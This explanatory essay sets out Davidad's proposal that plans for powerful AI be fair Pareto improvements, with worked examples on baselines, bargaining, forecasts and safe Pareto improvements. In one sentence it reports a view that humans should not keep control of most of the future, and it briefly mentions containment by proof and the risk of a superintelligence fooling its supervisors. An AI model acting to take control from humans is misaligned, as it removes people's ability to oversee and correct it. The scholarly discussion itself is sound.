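# Fair Pareto improvements as a standard for what AI should bring about

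## What a fair Pareto improvement is and why it was proposed for AI

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The idea is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto and is widely used in welfare economics, the study of which states of society are better than others. Whether someone is better or worse off depends on the point of comparison, called the baseline. A fair Pareto improvement also divides its gains in a way that meets some standard of fairness. In August 2023 the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as Davidad, proposed that plans for using very powerful AI should come as close as they can to a fair Pareto improvement.

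### A three-person example

Take three people, Ann, Ben and Cara, and let a number stand for how well things go for each of them.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cara | Pareto improvement on the baseline? | Pareto optimal among these five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 6 | 4 | – | No |
| Plan A | 12 | 6 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Plan B | 30 | 20 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Plan C | 13 | 9 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
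| Plan D | 19 | 6 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

Plan A passes although only Ann gains from it. Plan B fails because Cara loses one point, even though Ann and Ben gain 34 points between them.

An outcome is Pareto optimal when no available alternative is a Pareto improvement on it. Plan A is not optimal, because Plan C is better for all three people. Plan B is optimal, because every other row is worse for Ann and Ben. So an outcome can be Pareto optimal and still leave somebody below the baseline. Only the comparison with the baseline protects Cara, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal. If Cara had started at 2 instead of 4, the same Plan B would pass.

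The main attraction of the criterion is that applying it never requires comparing one person's numbers with another's. Multiplying all of Cara's numbers by a thousand would change none of the verdicts in the table. Nobody has to work out whether Cara's one lost point matters more than Ben's fourteen gained ones, a question that economists have long found hard to answer or even to make sense of. The second attraction is political. If the numbers capture what each person cares about, nobody has a reason to object to moving from the baseline to Plan C. That is about as close to unanimous consent as one could hope to get for a technology that might change everyone's life whether they agree to it or not.

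Because the Pareto criterion avoids comparisons between people, it leaves a lot undecided. Plans C and D each create nine points of gain. Plan C spreads them evenly and Plan D gives them all to Ann, yet both are Pareto improvements and Pareto optimal. "Fair" is meant to deal with cases like Plan D. But calling three points each an even split compares people's gains, so whoever writes the fairness rule has to take care not to bring those comparisons back.

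### Item 13 of Davidad's list

The proposal is the last of thirteen entries in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (Davidad, 2023), each with a sketched solution. The solutions all belong to one engineering scheme, which Davidad first called the Open Agency Architecture and later Safeguarded AI. In that scheme, a superintelligent system stays inside a secure container. Humans write a formal specification of what a plan must and must not do, and the system searches for a plan. The plan leaves the container only with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification, or meets it with high enough probability.

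Several entries concern "pivotal processes", courses of action large enough to end the period in which somebody's unsafe AI could cause a catastrophe. Davidad accepted that such a process would need dangerous capabilities, and held that countries would have to negotiate its objectives. In item 13, which covers what those objectives should look like, he wrote that we have a duty to propose processes that come "as close as possible" to being fair Pareto improvements for "all citizens". He wanted people to be better off both by their own standards and from what he called a depersonalised well-being perspective.

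The two measures can disagree. If a father gladly gives up his own comfort so that his children prosper, he may be better off by his own lights, because he gets what he wants most, even though his own life goes worse. Requiring a plan to satisfy both measures makes the standard stricter than the ordinary Pareto criterion on either measure alone. The words "as close as possible" make it less strict by allowing for the case in which no plan satisfies both completely, though the entry gives no way to measure how close a plan has come.

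Davidad gave two reasons for proposing this standard. The first, which he offered tentatively, was a reference to moral philosophy. The second was that engineers, governments and other stakeholders need to feel good about the work and be able to cooperate without hiding their goals from each other. This practical reason does not depend on any particular theory of ethics. A government that expects a plan to leave its citizens worse off has an incentive to withhold information or drop out.

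He proposes that the designers accept differing models of the world and differing specifications from all stakeholders, then search for a Nash bargaining solution relative to a random dictator. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal. Without a deal, a random dictator, meaning one person drawn by lot, would choose the outcome.

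The proposal was not meant to settle what humanity should ultimately want. The first entry on the same list recommends starting much smaller, with a specification of what would count as a catastrophe and perhaps a few bounded tasks such as supplying clean water. Davidad hoped this would give people more time to work on the harder problem, which he called "CEV-style" alignment.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on the combined extrapolated preferences of humanity. A person's extrapolated preferences are what she would want if she knew more and had reflected longer. If she wants a medicine because she doesn't know it is poison, her extrapolated preference is not to take it. The hard part is combining billions of such preferences when they conflict. One version, parliamentarian CEV (PCEV), gives each person a delegate, and the delegates negotiate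 over what the AI should do as if chance would settle the vote. Item 13 has a more modest purpose than CEV, but it must also combine conflicting preferences, and it borrows a similar device, the lottery over people.

### The baseline filters and the disagreement point shapes the bargain

The one-sentence solution did not specify what the randomly drawn dictator may do. Thomas Cederborg, replying under the list, assumed she could do anything, and pointed out that a few fanatics could then use the threat of winning the draw to extract terrible concessions from everyone else. Davidad answered that he meant the dictator only chooses which Pareto improvement happens, measured against a world with no superintelligence. She could not choose to hurt people, because the victims would be worse off than in that world.

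The clarification distinguishes the baseline from the disagreement point, which the phrase "random dictator baseline" had combined. The baseline determines which outcomes are admissible. The disagreement point is what the parties expect to get if they fail to agree, and it determines how much each can demand in the negotiation. The most natural reading of Davidad's two statements is that the baseline is the world without superintelligence, and the disagreement point is a lottery in which each person has an equal chance of being picked to choose among the outcomes that are better for everyone than that world.

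To see the difference, suppose Plan D favours one of Ann, Ben and Cara, and its counterparts favour the other two. Suppose also that a further plan, G, becomes possible if all three cooperate.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no superintelligence) | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Plan D, Ann's favourite | 19 | 6 | 4 |
| Plan E, Ben's favourite | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| Plan F, Cara's favourite | 10 | 6 | 13 |
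| Disagreement point (average of D, E and F) | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| Plan G | 15 | 11 | 9 |

Plan B from the first table is excluded because it leaves Cara below her baseline. A lottery then gives each person a one-in-three chance of choosing their favourite among the remaining plans. The lottery is worth an average of 13 to Ann, 9 to Ben and 7 to Cara, and none of them should accept a deal that offers less. Plan G gives each of them two points more than the lottery, so the product of their gains is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. No other plan beats the lottery for all three, so Plan G is the Nash bargaining solution.

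Without the filter, Ann's favorite could be a Plan H worth 32 to her, 6 to Ben and −100 to Cara. If Ann wins the draw, she picks H. If Ben wins, he picks Plan B, which leaves Cara at 3, and if Cara wins, she picks Plan F and gets 13. Cara's average is now (−100 + 3 + 13) / 3 = −28. She would therefore have reason to sign a deal that left her at −20, even though she would be 24 points worse off than if there were no AI at all. The

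 chance that Ann might pick Plan H changes what Cara would accept, even if the plan is never carried out.

The filter prevents this because every plan a dictator could choose leaves everyone at or above the baseline. The average of those plans therefore does too, as does any bargain that beats the average. But this protection requires at least one plan to pass the filter. If none does, the dictator has no plan to choose and the parties have no disagreement point to bargain from.

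### Why very large gains might make the standard easier to meet

The best-known argument that plans like C or G could exist for a whole planet comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. At a conference in London, Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, described futures that "more or less everyone" would strongly prefer, and argued that advanced AI could bring them within reach by enormously expanding productive capacity. He gave a fuller version of the argument in a 2024 essay with the same title.

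Suppose two parties each hold half of a fixed stock of resources. Whatever one gains the other loses, so their interests are directly opposed. Drexler compared what happens when the stock grows by 50% with what happens when it grows by a factor of a thousand. He assumed that the value of resources to their owner rises with their logarithm, so each doubling is worth as much as the one before. The figures below use natural logarithms and a starting stock of 1.

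| Growth of the total | A's gain in utility from an even split | A's gain from taking 90% | What then happens to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | Falls from 0.5 to 0.15 |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | Rises from 0.5 to 100 |

If growth is modest and A takes 90% of the total, A more than doubles its benefit compared with an even split, but B is ruined. If growth is thousandfold, B ends up two hundred times richer than before even when A takes 90%, and A benefits less than a tenth more than it would from an even split. Large growth therefore makes far more divisions of the total Pareto improvements and gives the parties less reason to fight over which one to pick.

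Under logarithmic utility, going from half the total to 90% of it adds the same 0.59 to utility whatever the size of the total. This gain looks small only when compared with the gain from an even split. Drexler recognized this, and argued in a note to the essay that the logarithmic model misdescribes people here, because most of us, from where we stand today, would work much harder to get from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million.

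His other reply is about risk, and it works even if one keeps the logarithms. A grab for 90% invites conflict. If a failed grab leaves A where it started, then with 50% growth trying is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below about 59%. With thousandfold growth the limit drops to about 8%, and lower still if the conflict could destroy what A already has. The argument depends on a condition that Drexler himself stressed, that the parties face the expansion as a single large decision. If they face a long series of small steps instead, each step again resembles the first row of the table.

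Drexler also claimed less than Davidad's standard demands. In the essay, "(almost) everyone" is better off and "(almost) no one" is worse off, compared with the current state of the world rather than with a future that lacks superintelligence. He was writing mainly about rivalry over resources. Relative status is a partial exception, because growth cannot give everybody a higher rank, and he conceded that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic". In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of essays and his latest statement of the argument, Drexler still holds that abundance can reduce the incentive for existential gambles. He adds that it does not make anyone secure, and that rivals also need effective defences and ways to verify that nobody is preparing to strike. Abundance is therefore a good reason to think that admissible outcomes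 exist when people mostly want more for themselves, but a much weaker one when they want something to happen to somebody else.

### Where the proposal stands in 2025 and 2026

Davidad's views have changed a lot since 2023, though he has not clearly retracted his earlier position. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue from January 2026, he and Vals discussed why he had become more optimistic about AI. He now expected the default path of development to lead to systems that could end the dangerous period in a broadly acceptable way, and he cited Drexler's Paretotopia as his picture of this. He also said that the Good "must offer a Pareto improvement", and his reason was new. He thinks of ethics as a kind of agreement among minds that cannot reach or communicate with each other and can only reason about what the others would do. Because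 these minds cannot coerce each other, an arrangement has to offer something to everyone who joins.

That is a claim about what wise minds would converge on. Item 13 was a duty for people drafting plans, which the dialogue neither repeats nor withdraws. But some of what he said there is hard to reconcile with the old mechanism. He doubted that independent minds would all agree on "one human, one vote", because it is hard to say in general what counts as one individual. A lottery with one ticket per person requires counting individuals. He also expected any version of CEV that truly converged to agree with him that humans should not keep control of most of the future.

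The political premise no longer holds either. Davidad was running a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, when ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would change course. Because frontier AI was progressing rapidly, it would widen its mathematical toolkit instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use the tools. Davidad left the programme in 2026. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a Cognitive Revolution interview published that July, he said that all his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed international coordination on a safe way of using AI. He no longer thought this politically feasible, although he thought narrower agreements against misuse still were. A bargain among all stakeholders needs someone to convene and enforce it. Without that coordination, item 13 is more useful as a standard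 for judging outcomes than as a procedure that anyone is likely to carry out soon.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts research agendas by Davidad's thirteen problems. It lists four agendas under the last problem, which concerns fair Pareto improvements, compared with 29 under goals that generalise badly and 26 under the risk that a superintelligence fools its supervisors. The count of four may well overstate the work specifically on Pareto improvements, because the reviewers renamed the problem "Fair, sane pivotal processes" and widened it to include inappropriate concentrations of power, so an agenda could count without addressing the Pareto criterion. They also warned, in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, that they had spent only about two hours on each entry.

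### Cederborg's challenge and the choices it forces

After the clarification, Cederborg replied that two people in a population of billions are enough to rule out every Pareto improvement. This happens if both believe that heretics must suffer, no compensation would make either of them tolerate an AI that spares heretics, and each human being is considered a heretic by at least one of them. Any outcome that improves anyone's life is then worse in the view of at least one of the two, so it is not a Pareto improvement.

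Whether that argument succeeds depends on details that the one-sentence proposal left open. Specifying the standard requires choosing a baseline, deciding who belongs to the population, and defining what counts as better off when some people want others to lose. One can then test whether any outcome meets the standard for billions of people. If none does, one can exclude hostile preferences, give each person a say over preferences that concern them, or loosen the requirement. Once an outcome passes, the gains still have to be divided.

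## Choosing the baseline that outcomes must beat

The choice of baseline changes which plans pass. Davidad measured plans against a world with no superintelligence. A standard could instead use today's situation, the result of everyone carrying out whatever threats they can make, or a world in which people respect each other's rights.

Take Ann, Ben and Cara again, with new numbers. Ann's family seized a field from Cara's family and still farms it, and Ann is the strongest of the three. If nobody builds a superintelligence, a long drought will hurt everyone. Plan J leaves the field with Ann, and Plan K gives it back to Cara.

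| Baseline | Ann, Ben, Cara | Plan J (6, 6, 3) | Plan K (4, 6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's situation | 5, 5, 4 | Fails: Cara loses 1 | Fails: Ann loses 1 |
| Forecast without superintelligence | 4, 4, 2 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone carries out their threats | 2, 1, −12 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone respects rights, so Cara has her field | 3, 5, 6 | Fails: Cara loses 3 | Passes |

### Today's situation

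The main advantage of using today's situation as the baseline is that people can observe it. Cara knows what she has, so she doesn't need to trust a forecast made by the people who want to carry out the plan. This baseline also fits how people experience loss. If Cara had 4 and now has 3, she will probably feel cheated, and hearing that she would otherwise have had 2 may not console her much.

Today's situation is a poor baseline because it won't last, whatever anyone decides about AI. A ten-year-old in a fast-growing country can expect to be much richer at forty than her parents are now. Measured against today, a plan that left her slightly above her present standard of living would count as making her better off, even if it took away most of the gains she could have expected. An 85-year-old man's health will soon decline, and a plan that didn't prevent this would count as making him worse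 off, though it did nothing to cause the decline.

There is also a moral objection, usually called the status quo objection, that a baseline protects whatever injustice it contains. Plan K fails against today's situation only because Ann loses a field that her family stole. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million for the slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Parliament had its own political reasons, but a Pareto test against the situation of 1833 would also have required compensating the slaveholders, because abolition without payment would have left them worse off.

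Bargaining doesn't remove the problem. In *Right constraints*, the political theorist Percy Lehning (1990) pointed out that an unfair starting position is likely to lead to an unfair result. If Ann starts with the field, she can keep it and still demand a share of any new gains.

People also tend to prefer an arrangement because it already exists. This status quo bias probably makes today's situation seem like a more neutral baseline than it is. One way to check for it is to imagine the history reversed. If Cara's family had seized a field from Ann's, the same rule would protect Cara, and only the holder of the land would have changed.

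A defender of this baseline has two decent replies. The first is that a Pareto test can only veto plans, so it stops an AI from taking Ann's field but leaves courts and parliaments free to return it later. This reply is weaker if the AI will determine most of what happens afterwards, because there may be no later chance to correct anything. The second is that large gains make it easier to compensate people. A plan worth 6 to Ann, 7 to Ben and 7 to Cara could return the field and still pass. Cara would be better off than if the plan were vetoed, though many people will think it wrong to pay Ann for giving back stolen property.

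### A forecast of the world without superintelligence

Davidad's baseline is closer to what people ordinarily mean by harm. It compares what happens to a person under a plan with what would otherwise have happened to her. The baseline includes the growth the ten-year-old could expect, and the decline the old man would have suffered anyway doesn't count as harm done by the plan. But nobody can observe how people would fare in a world without superintelligence, so somebody has to forecast it.

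The baseline could be a world where one project holds back, or one where nobody anywhere builds a superintelligence. Cederborg's arguments also involve a world where the AI exists but does nothing. If one project holds back, others may go ahead, perhaps with less care, so an honest forecast of what happens without the plan may include somebody else's dangerous AI. If that AI would kill everyone, any plan that leaves people with lives worth living will pass, including one that makes most of them poorer than they are today. A developer would also have an incentive to describe its rivals as reckless, because a worse forecast makes its own plan easier to approve.

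If "no superintelligence" means none anywhere, somebody has to stop every project, and the forecast depends on how they do it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move underground or to less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might push the work into the military. Enforcement might require a control apparatus that makes the world more totalitarian. Bostrom offered these as warnings about pauses, but they also show why extending present trends isn't enough to forecast this baseline.

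His larger point is that "the baseline is not safe". About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and nearly everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves enormously. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

The simplest of his models compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, people live another 40 years on average, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of just over 30. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. It then raises average life expectancy if

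(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

An average can't show whether a change is a Pareto improvement, because the Pareto criterion applies to each person separately. Suppose an AI launch has probability x of killing everyone and otherwise leads to medicine that adds 20 years to every life. Someone with 5 years left gains in expectation if (1 − x) × 25 > 5, which holds for any risk below 80%. Someone with 60 years left gains only if (1 − x) × 80 > 60, which requires a risk below 25%. A launch with a 50% risk would therefore raise the first person's life expectancy and lower the second's.

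With 1,400 years on offer, both gain from that launch compared with never having superintelligence. But the launch could also happen later. Bostrom went on to model its timing, assuming that the risk falls as safety research progresses. The figures below apply his formula to two individuals, with a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. They assume that each person's yearly risk of death stays constant until the launch.

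| | Expected years for someone with 5 years left | Expected years for someone with 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever launches | 5 | 60 |
| Launch now, 50% risk | 700 | 700 |
| Launch in nine years, 19% risk | About 190 | About 980 |

Launching now passes easily when the baseline is a world that never gets superintelligence. It fails when the baseline is a world that gets it in nine years, because the younger person loses about 280 expected years. Waiting nine years also fails when the baseline is launching now, because the older person will probably be dead by then. Bostrom similarly concluded that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer earlier dates than people who are comfortable and secure. Because the result depends on the baseline, a developer who wants to launch early has a reason to choose "never", and a critic who wants to wait has a reason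 to choose "later".

These calculations also measure only length of life. Bostrom noted that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately, and his later models allow for this aversion to risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström argued that the problem is much more serious, because most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to a thousand. People also care about future generations, a concern Bostrom deliberately set aside. A note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that other important factors would have to be considered before deciding which timeline is best overall.

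Haggstrom was especially troubled that Bostrom didn't mention consent. He conceded that requiring everyone's consent would be a blanket prohibition, which even he finds excessive, and asked for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population instead. A strict Pareto test has a similar problem if it relies on each person's own forecast, because anyone who expects to do well enough without superintelligence can block every risky plan. Imposing a single official forecast avoids this, but then the test no longer shows that everyone would agree.

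### What people could force on each other

Philosophers who base justice on a contract also need a disagreement point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "no agreement position" and notes that it may be more or less hostile depending on how a theorist imagines life without rules of morality or justice. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier considered and rejected two hostile versions. The first, from the economist James Buchanan, is what happens when people pursue their own interests without cooperating. The second, from the game theorist John Harsanyi, is the threat point, where each party does whatever gives it the most leverage over the other, even when that leaves it worse off.

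The argument for a hostile baseline is that it's realistic. If Ann can get 5 by force, she has no self-interested reason to accept an agreement worth 4, and the same goes for a government with a powerful army. An agreement that ignores this may not last.

The argument against this baseline is that it rewards the ability to hurt people. In the first table, Cara would end up at −12 if everyone carried out their threats. A plan worth 12 to Ann, 2 to Ben and −10 to Cara would therefore pass, even though it leaves Cara 14 points worse off than she is today. The baseline also gives everyone a reason to acquire better threats before the test is applied. That seems like a bad incentive to build into a standard for AI, which could make threats far more effective.

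Gauthier also doubted that hostile baselines are as realistic as they look. He argued that cooperation tends to be unstable if it allows people to take advantage of others, because it then depends on ideologies, entrenched historical factors and differences in technology. For example, if Ann's advantage comes from a better weapon, the agreement becomes unstable once Cara gets one too.

Threats can also affect Davidad's baseline. Suppose Ann is credibly preparing to attack Cara's farm. An accurate forecast of the world without superintelligence would include the attack and might put Cara at −5 instead of 2. A plan that leaves her at −4 would then pass, and Ann would have lowered the standard by preparing to attack. Anyone using a forecast therefore has to decide whether to count the harm people would do to each other. Leaving it out requires a theory of rights, meaning an account of what people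 may and may not do to each other.

### A baseline of rights

Gauthier's account starts from John Locke's condition that people who take land should leave "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick reinterpreted this as a ban on making others worse off, and Gauthier extended it from property to all interaction between people who hope to cooperate. His version, which he called the proviso, prohibits anyone from improving their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's.

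"Worsens" needs its own point of comparison. As the philosopher Paul Torek explains it, Gauthier compares the outcome of an interaction with what each person could have expected if the other had been absent. If Ann walks past while Ben is drowning, she hasn't worsened his situation, because he would have drowned even if she had been absent, but she has worsened it if she pushed him in. If her mill pollutes his stream and she profits from it, she owes him full compensation for his loss, though not necessarily the price he could charge for clean water.

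Gauthier derived a set of rights from this rule. According to Lehning, the rule first gives each person the exclusive use of their own body and abilities, then compensation for harm, and finally exclusive possession of land and goods when this benefits everyone. Each stage must leave people with at least as much as they could expect from the one before. People start bargaining with what these rights give them, and they bargain only over what cooperation adds. In the example, Cara starts with the field because she would have had it if Ann's family had never been there.

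Using Gauthier's proviso to set the baseline deals with the status quo objection much better than using today's situation does. Gauthier accepted that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". But the proviso still allows large inequalities, because people's natural talents are part of what they bring to the bargain. Lehning objected that nobody bargains over these unequal starting points, even though they influence everything that follows.

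Gauthier's proviso can be harsh for people who depend on others. Suppose Cara is severely disabled and would have nothing without her carers. Gauthier distinguished worsening someone's situation from failing to improve it, so each carer could stop helping without violating the proviso. Cara's baseline could then be 0, and a plan that reduced her from 4 today to 1 would pass. Today's situation is the safer baseline for her.

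More fundamentally, the philosopher John Rawls saw no point in estimating how well each person would have done outside society and adjusting their share accordingly. Other people taught Ann to speak and farm, and made her tools, so it is hard to say what she could produce alone. Gauthier's test works better for particular interactions, such as the polluted stream, than for a person's whole life.

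Lehning suggested that people first agree on the rights that define the starting position, and then bargain over the gains from cooperation. But the first agreement also needs a no-agreement position, so the question of the baseline comes up again. Gauthier's answer was that an ideal chooser who didn't know which person she was would pick the same proviso. Her ignorance keeps her from tailoring the rule to her own advantage, but the people who then live under it still start with unequal talents.

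Another way to define a rights baseline is to ask where one person ends and another begins. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argued that utility theory lacks the concept of a boundary, a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings. A cell has a membrane, a person has skin and a country has a border. He suggested that boundaries could provide a fallback for negotiations. If the parties can't agree, each keeps to its own side. In the example, Ann could refuse to trade with Cara, but she couldn't threaten to burn down Cara's house.

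Critch has also suggested that one might treat people as having already agreed to this fallback without communicating, because each could work out what the others would accept. Cederborg objected that the two fanatics who rule out every Pareto improvement would block this agreement too. His objection seems right against the claim that everyone has agreed, but someone could still defend boundaries as a baseline on other grounds, for instance that nobody should get a better deal by threatening to cross one.

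The practical implications of the boundary baseline are less clear. Noise, smoke and light cross boundaries all the time, so a rule against every crossing would prohibit ordinary activities. A new machine can also destroy Ben's livelihood without crossing any of his boundaries. We would still have to forecast how everyone would live if they respected each other's boundaries, and people would disagree about that forecast too.

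A standard could combine baselines by giving each person the higher of today's situation and the rights baseline, which in the first table means 5 for Ann, 5 for Ben and 6 for Cara. Plans J and K both fail this stricter test, but a plan worth 7 to each person passes against every baseline in the table. If the gains are as large as Drexler expects, a strict baseline may rule out few worthwhile plans where people mostly want material goods. If the gains are modest, somebody has to choose which baseline to use. The best single option then looks like a forecast that leaves out the harm people would unjustly do to each other, because it measures what the plan changes without rewarding threats. People would still have to agree on the forecast, which may be the hardest part.

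### When differing forecasts produce false unanimity

Everyone can approve of a plan because they disagree about the facts. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". Baselines built on forecasts are especially vulnerable to this problem.

Suppose a plan is certain to give Ann and Ben 10 points each. What would happen without the plan depends on whether some theory is true, such as one about where a drought will strike.

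| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| With the plan | 10 | 10 |
| Without the plan, if the theory is true | 0 | 18 |
| Without the plan, if the theory is false | 18 | 0 |

If the theory is true, Ann gains 10 points from the plan and Ben loses 8. If it is false, Ben gains 10 and Ann loses 8. Ann is 90% sure that the theory is true, and Ben is 90% sure that it is false. Each therefore expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2 points. They both vote for the plan, although one of them will lose 8 points. The loser may never find out, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the plan.

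Ann and Ben's agreement differs from agreement to a gamble in which everyone accepts the same odds. In a footnote, Bostrom says that his risk figure could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. If a launch were certain to kill half of all people, and nobody knew which half, then on his assumptions everyone could reasonably expect 700 years from the same evidence. The plan would still be monstrous, and half the population would lose everything, but agreement to it wouldn't depend on contradictory beliefs, as Ann and Ben's does.

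Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a test for such cases in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014). Each person must expect to gain according to their own beliefs, as in the ordinary criterion. There must also be a single set of probabilities under which everyone would gain, though it doesn't have to be correct and nobody has to believe it.

The plan for Ann and Ben passes. If both thought the theory had a 50% chance of being true, each would expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 point. Any shared probability between 4/9 and 5/9 gives both an expected gain. If the possible loss were 12 points instead of 8, Ann and Ben would still vote yes, because each would expect to gain 7.8 points under their original beliefs. But Ann has an expected gain only if the probability of the theory is above 6/11, and Ben only if it is below 5/11. The plan would therefore fail, because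 no single probability satisfies both conditions.

The test therefore catches plans that look good only because people are betting against each other, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody ends up worse off. For that, a plan would have to pass under every theory that people take seriously, and very few plans may do so with a technology as uncertain as superintelligence.

Compensation could help in principle. When the possible loss is 8, the winner could pay the loser 9 points, and each would finish 1 point ahead. But someone has to determine who won. Unlike a dispute about tomorrow's weather, a dispute about a world without superintelligence may never be settled, because that world never comes to exist. Bostrom notes that different groups may have different beliefs about how risky advanced AI is and how good life would be afterwards. So even a unanimous vote for a plan would be weaker evidence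 than it seems, unless we also knew what the voters expected to happen without it.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Differing expectations can also prevent people from making a deal that would help everyone. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash. If only one dares, that driver does better than the one who swerves. The drivers could rule out a crash by agreeing to toss a coin to decide who swerves. But if each is confident that the other will swerve anyway, neither has a reason to agree to the toss.

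Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced a way around this problem in 2022. They imagined people who leave a decision to delegates, such as AI systems, without knowing how the delegates will resolve it. The people can agree to change the delegates' instructions. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would have been under the original instructions, however the delegates would have resolved the decision.

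*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), for example, studies players who act through computer programs. It describes a safe improvement as a rule that replaces any combination of programs with another that is at least as good for every player. One such rule is renegotiation, in which the programs first work out what they would have done by default. If the result would be wasteful, they switch to one that is better for every player.

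*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The second driver has an extra option, to concede, which gives the first driver 8 points and the second driver 0. The second driver always does better by swerving, so a rational driver would never concede. But conceding produces a total of 8 points, while the other options never produce more than 6. If the drivers can make binding commitments and transfer points to each other, they can use this surplus.

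The drivers do this by playing a symbolic version of the game. Each secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", after both have committed to an outcome for each combination of answers.

| What they write down | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the new game | What they actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a crash; otherwise both swerve |
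| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, and first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, and first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, and first pays 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This halves all the differences between payoffs but keeps their proportions, so a driver who would have dared in the original game has the same reason to dare in the new one. No combination of choices leaves either driver worse off than it did before, so both can accept the change even if they disagree completely about who will swerve.

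*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formalizes the underlying idea by matching each outcome of the original game with one or more outcomes that could replace it in the new game. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if these replacements never make anyone worse off and at least one possible outcome becomes strictly better. Under these assumptions, nobody has to forecast the default, so conflicting beliefs about who would have won can't produce false unanimity.

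The guarantee holds only if players treat two games with the same structure in the same way. If a driver dares more often because a crash now loses him 2 points instead of 9, he could end up worse off. Safe improvements also don't always exist. Without the option to concede, neither driver could gain on the payoffs (5, 1) and (1, 5) unless the other lost. Each driver's payoffs of 1 and 5 would therefore have to stay the same, and a rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if players can also trade with outsiders, through something like an insurance contract, safe improvements exist in almost every game whose total payoff isn't fixed.

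The wider approach can also help in choosing between institutions. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers somebody who must decide whether Alice and Bob will play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice may depend on how they would play Chicken. In other cases, one can show that a game is better for both players than another without predicting how they would play either. That would be useful for an AI agreement between governments that disagree about who would win a conflict but can agree to make any conflict less destructive.

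However, a safe Pareto improvement can still be unfair. Its baseline is whatever the delegates would have done by default, including any bullying. If the second driver always swerves because he is afraid of the first, they get 5 and 1 in the original game and 5 and 3 in the new one. The second driver is better off, but he still gets less than the first because he is afraid.

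## Deciding who belongs to the population

A baseline gives the level each person would otherwise have, but somebody also has to decide whose levels count. Davidad's wording was "all citizens", which, taken literally, leaves out millions of stateless people. If it means only citizens of the negotiating countries, it also leaves out everybody in other countries. The population could instead be all living humans, all beings that can feel, or everyone who will ever live.

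Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are citizens of the country that builds the AI, and Dov lives downstream in another country. Ann keeps hens.

| | Baseline | Plan L | Plan M | Plan N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Cara | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Dov | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Each hen | −2 | −3 | −3 | −1 |

Plan L passes if only citizens count, but it fails if all living humans count, because Dov loses. Plan M makes every human better off but the hens worse off. Plan N passes even if the hens count, but it gives each citizen two points less than Plan L.

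Whereas adding a person to the population under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) dilutes everyone else's influence, a Pareto test gives the new member a veto without weakening anyone else's. The others lose any plan the new member would block, and in a population of billions, the vetoes may together rule out every plan.

### The case for counting only humans

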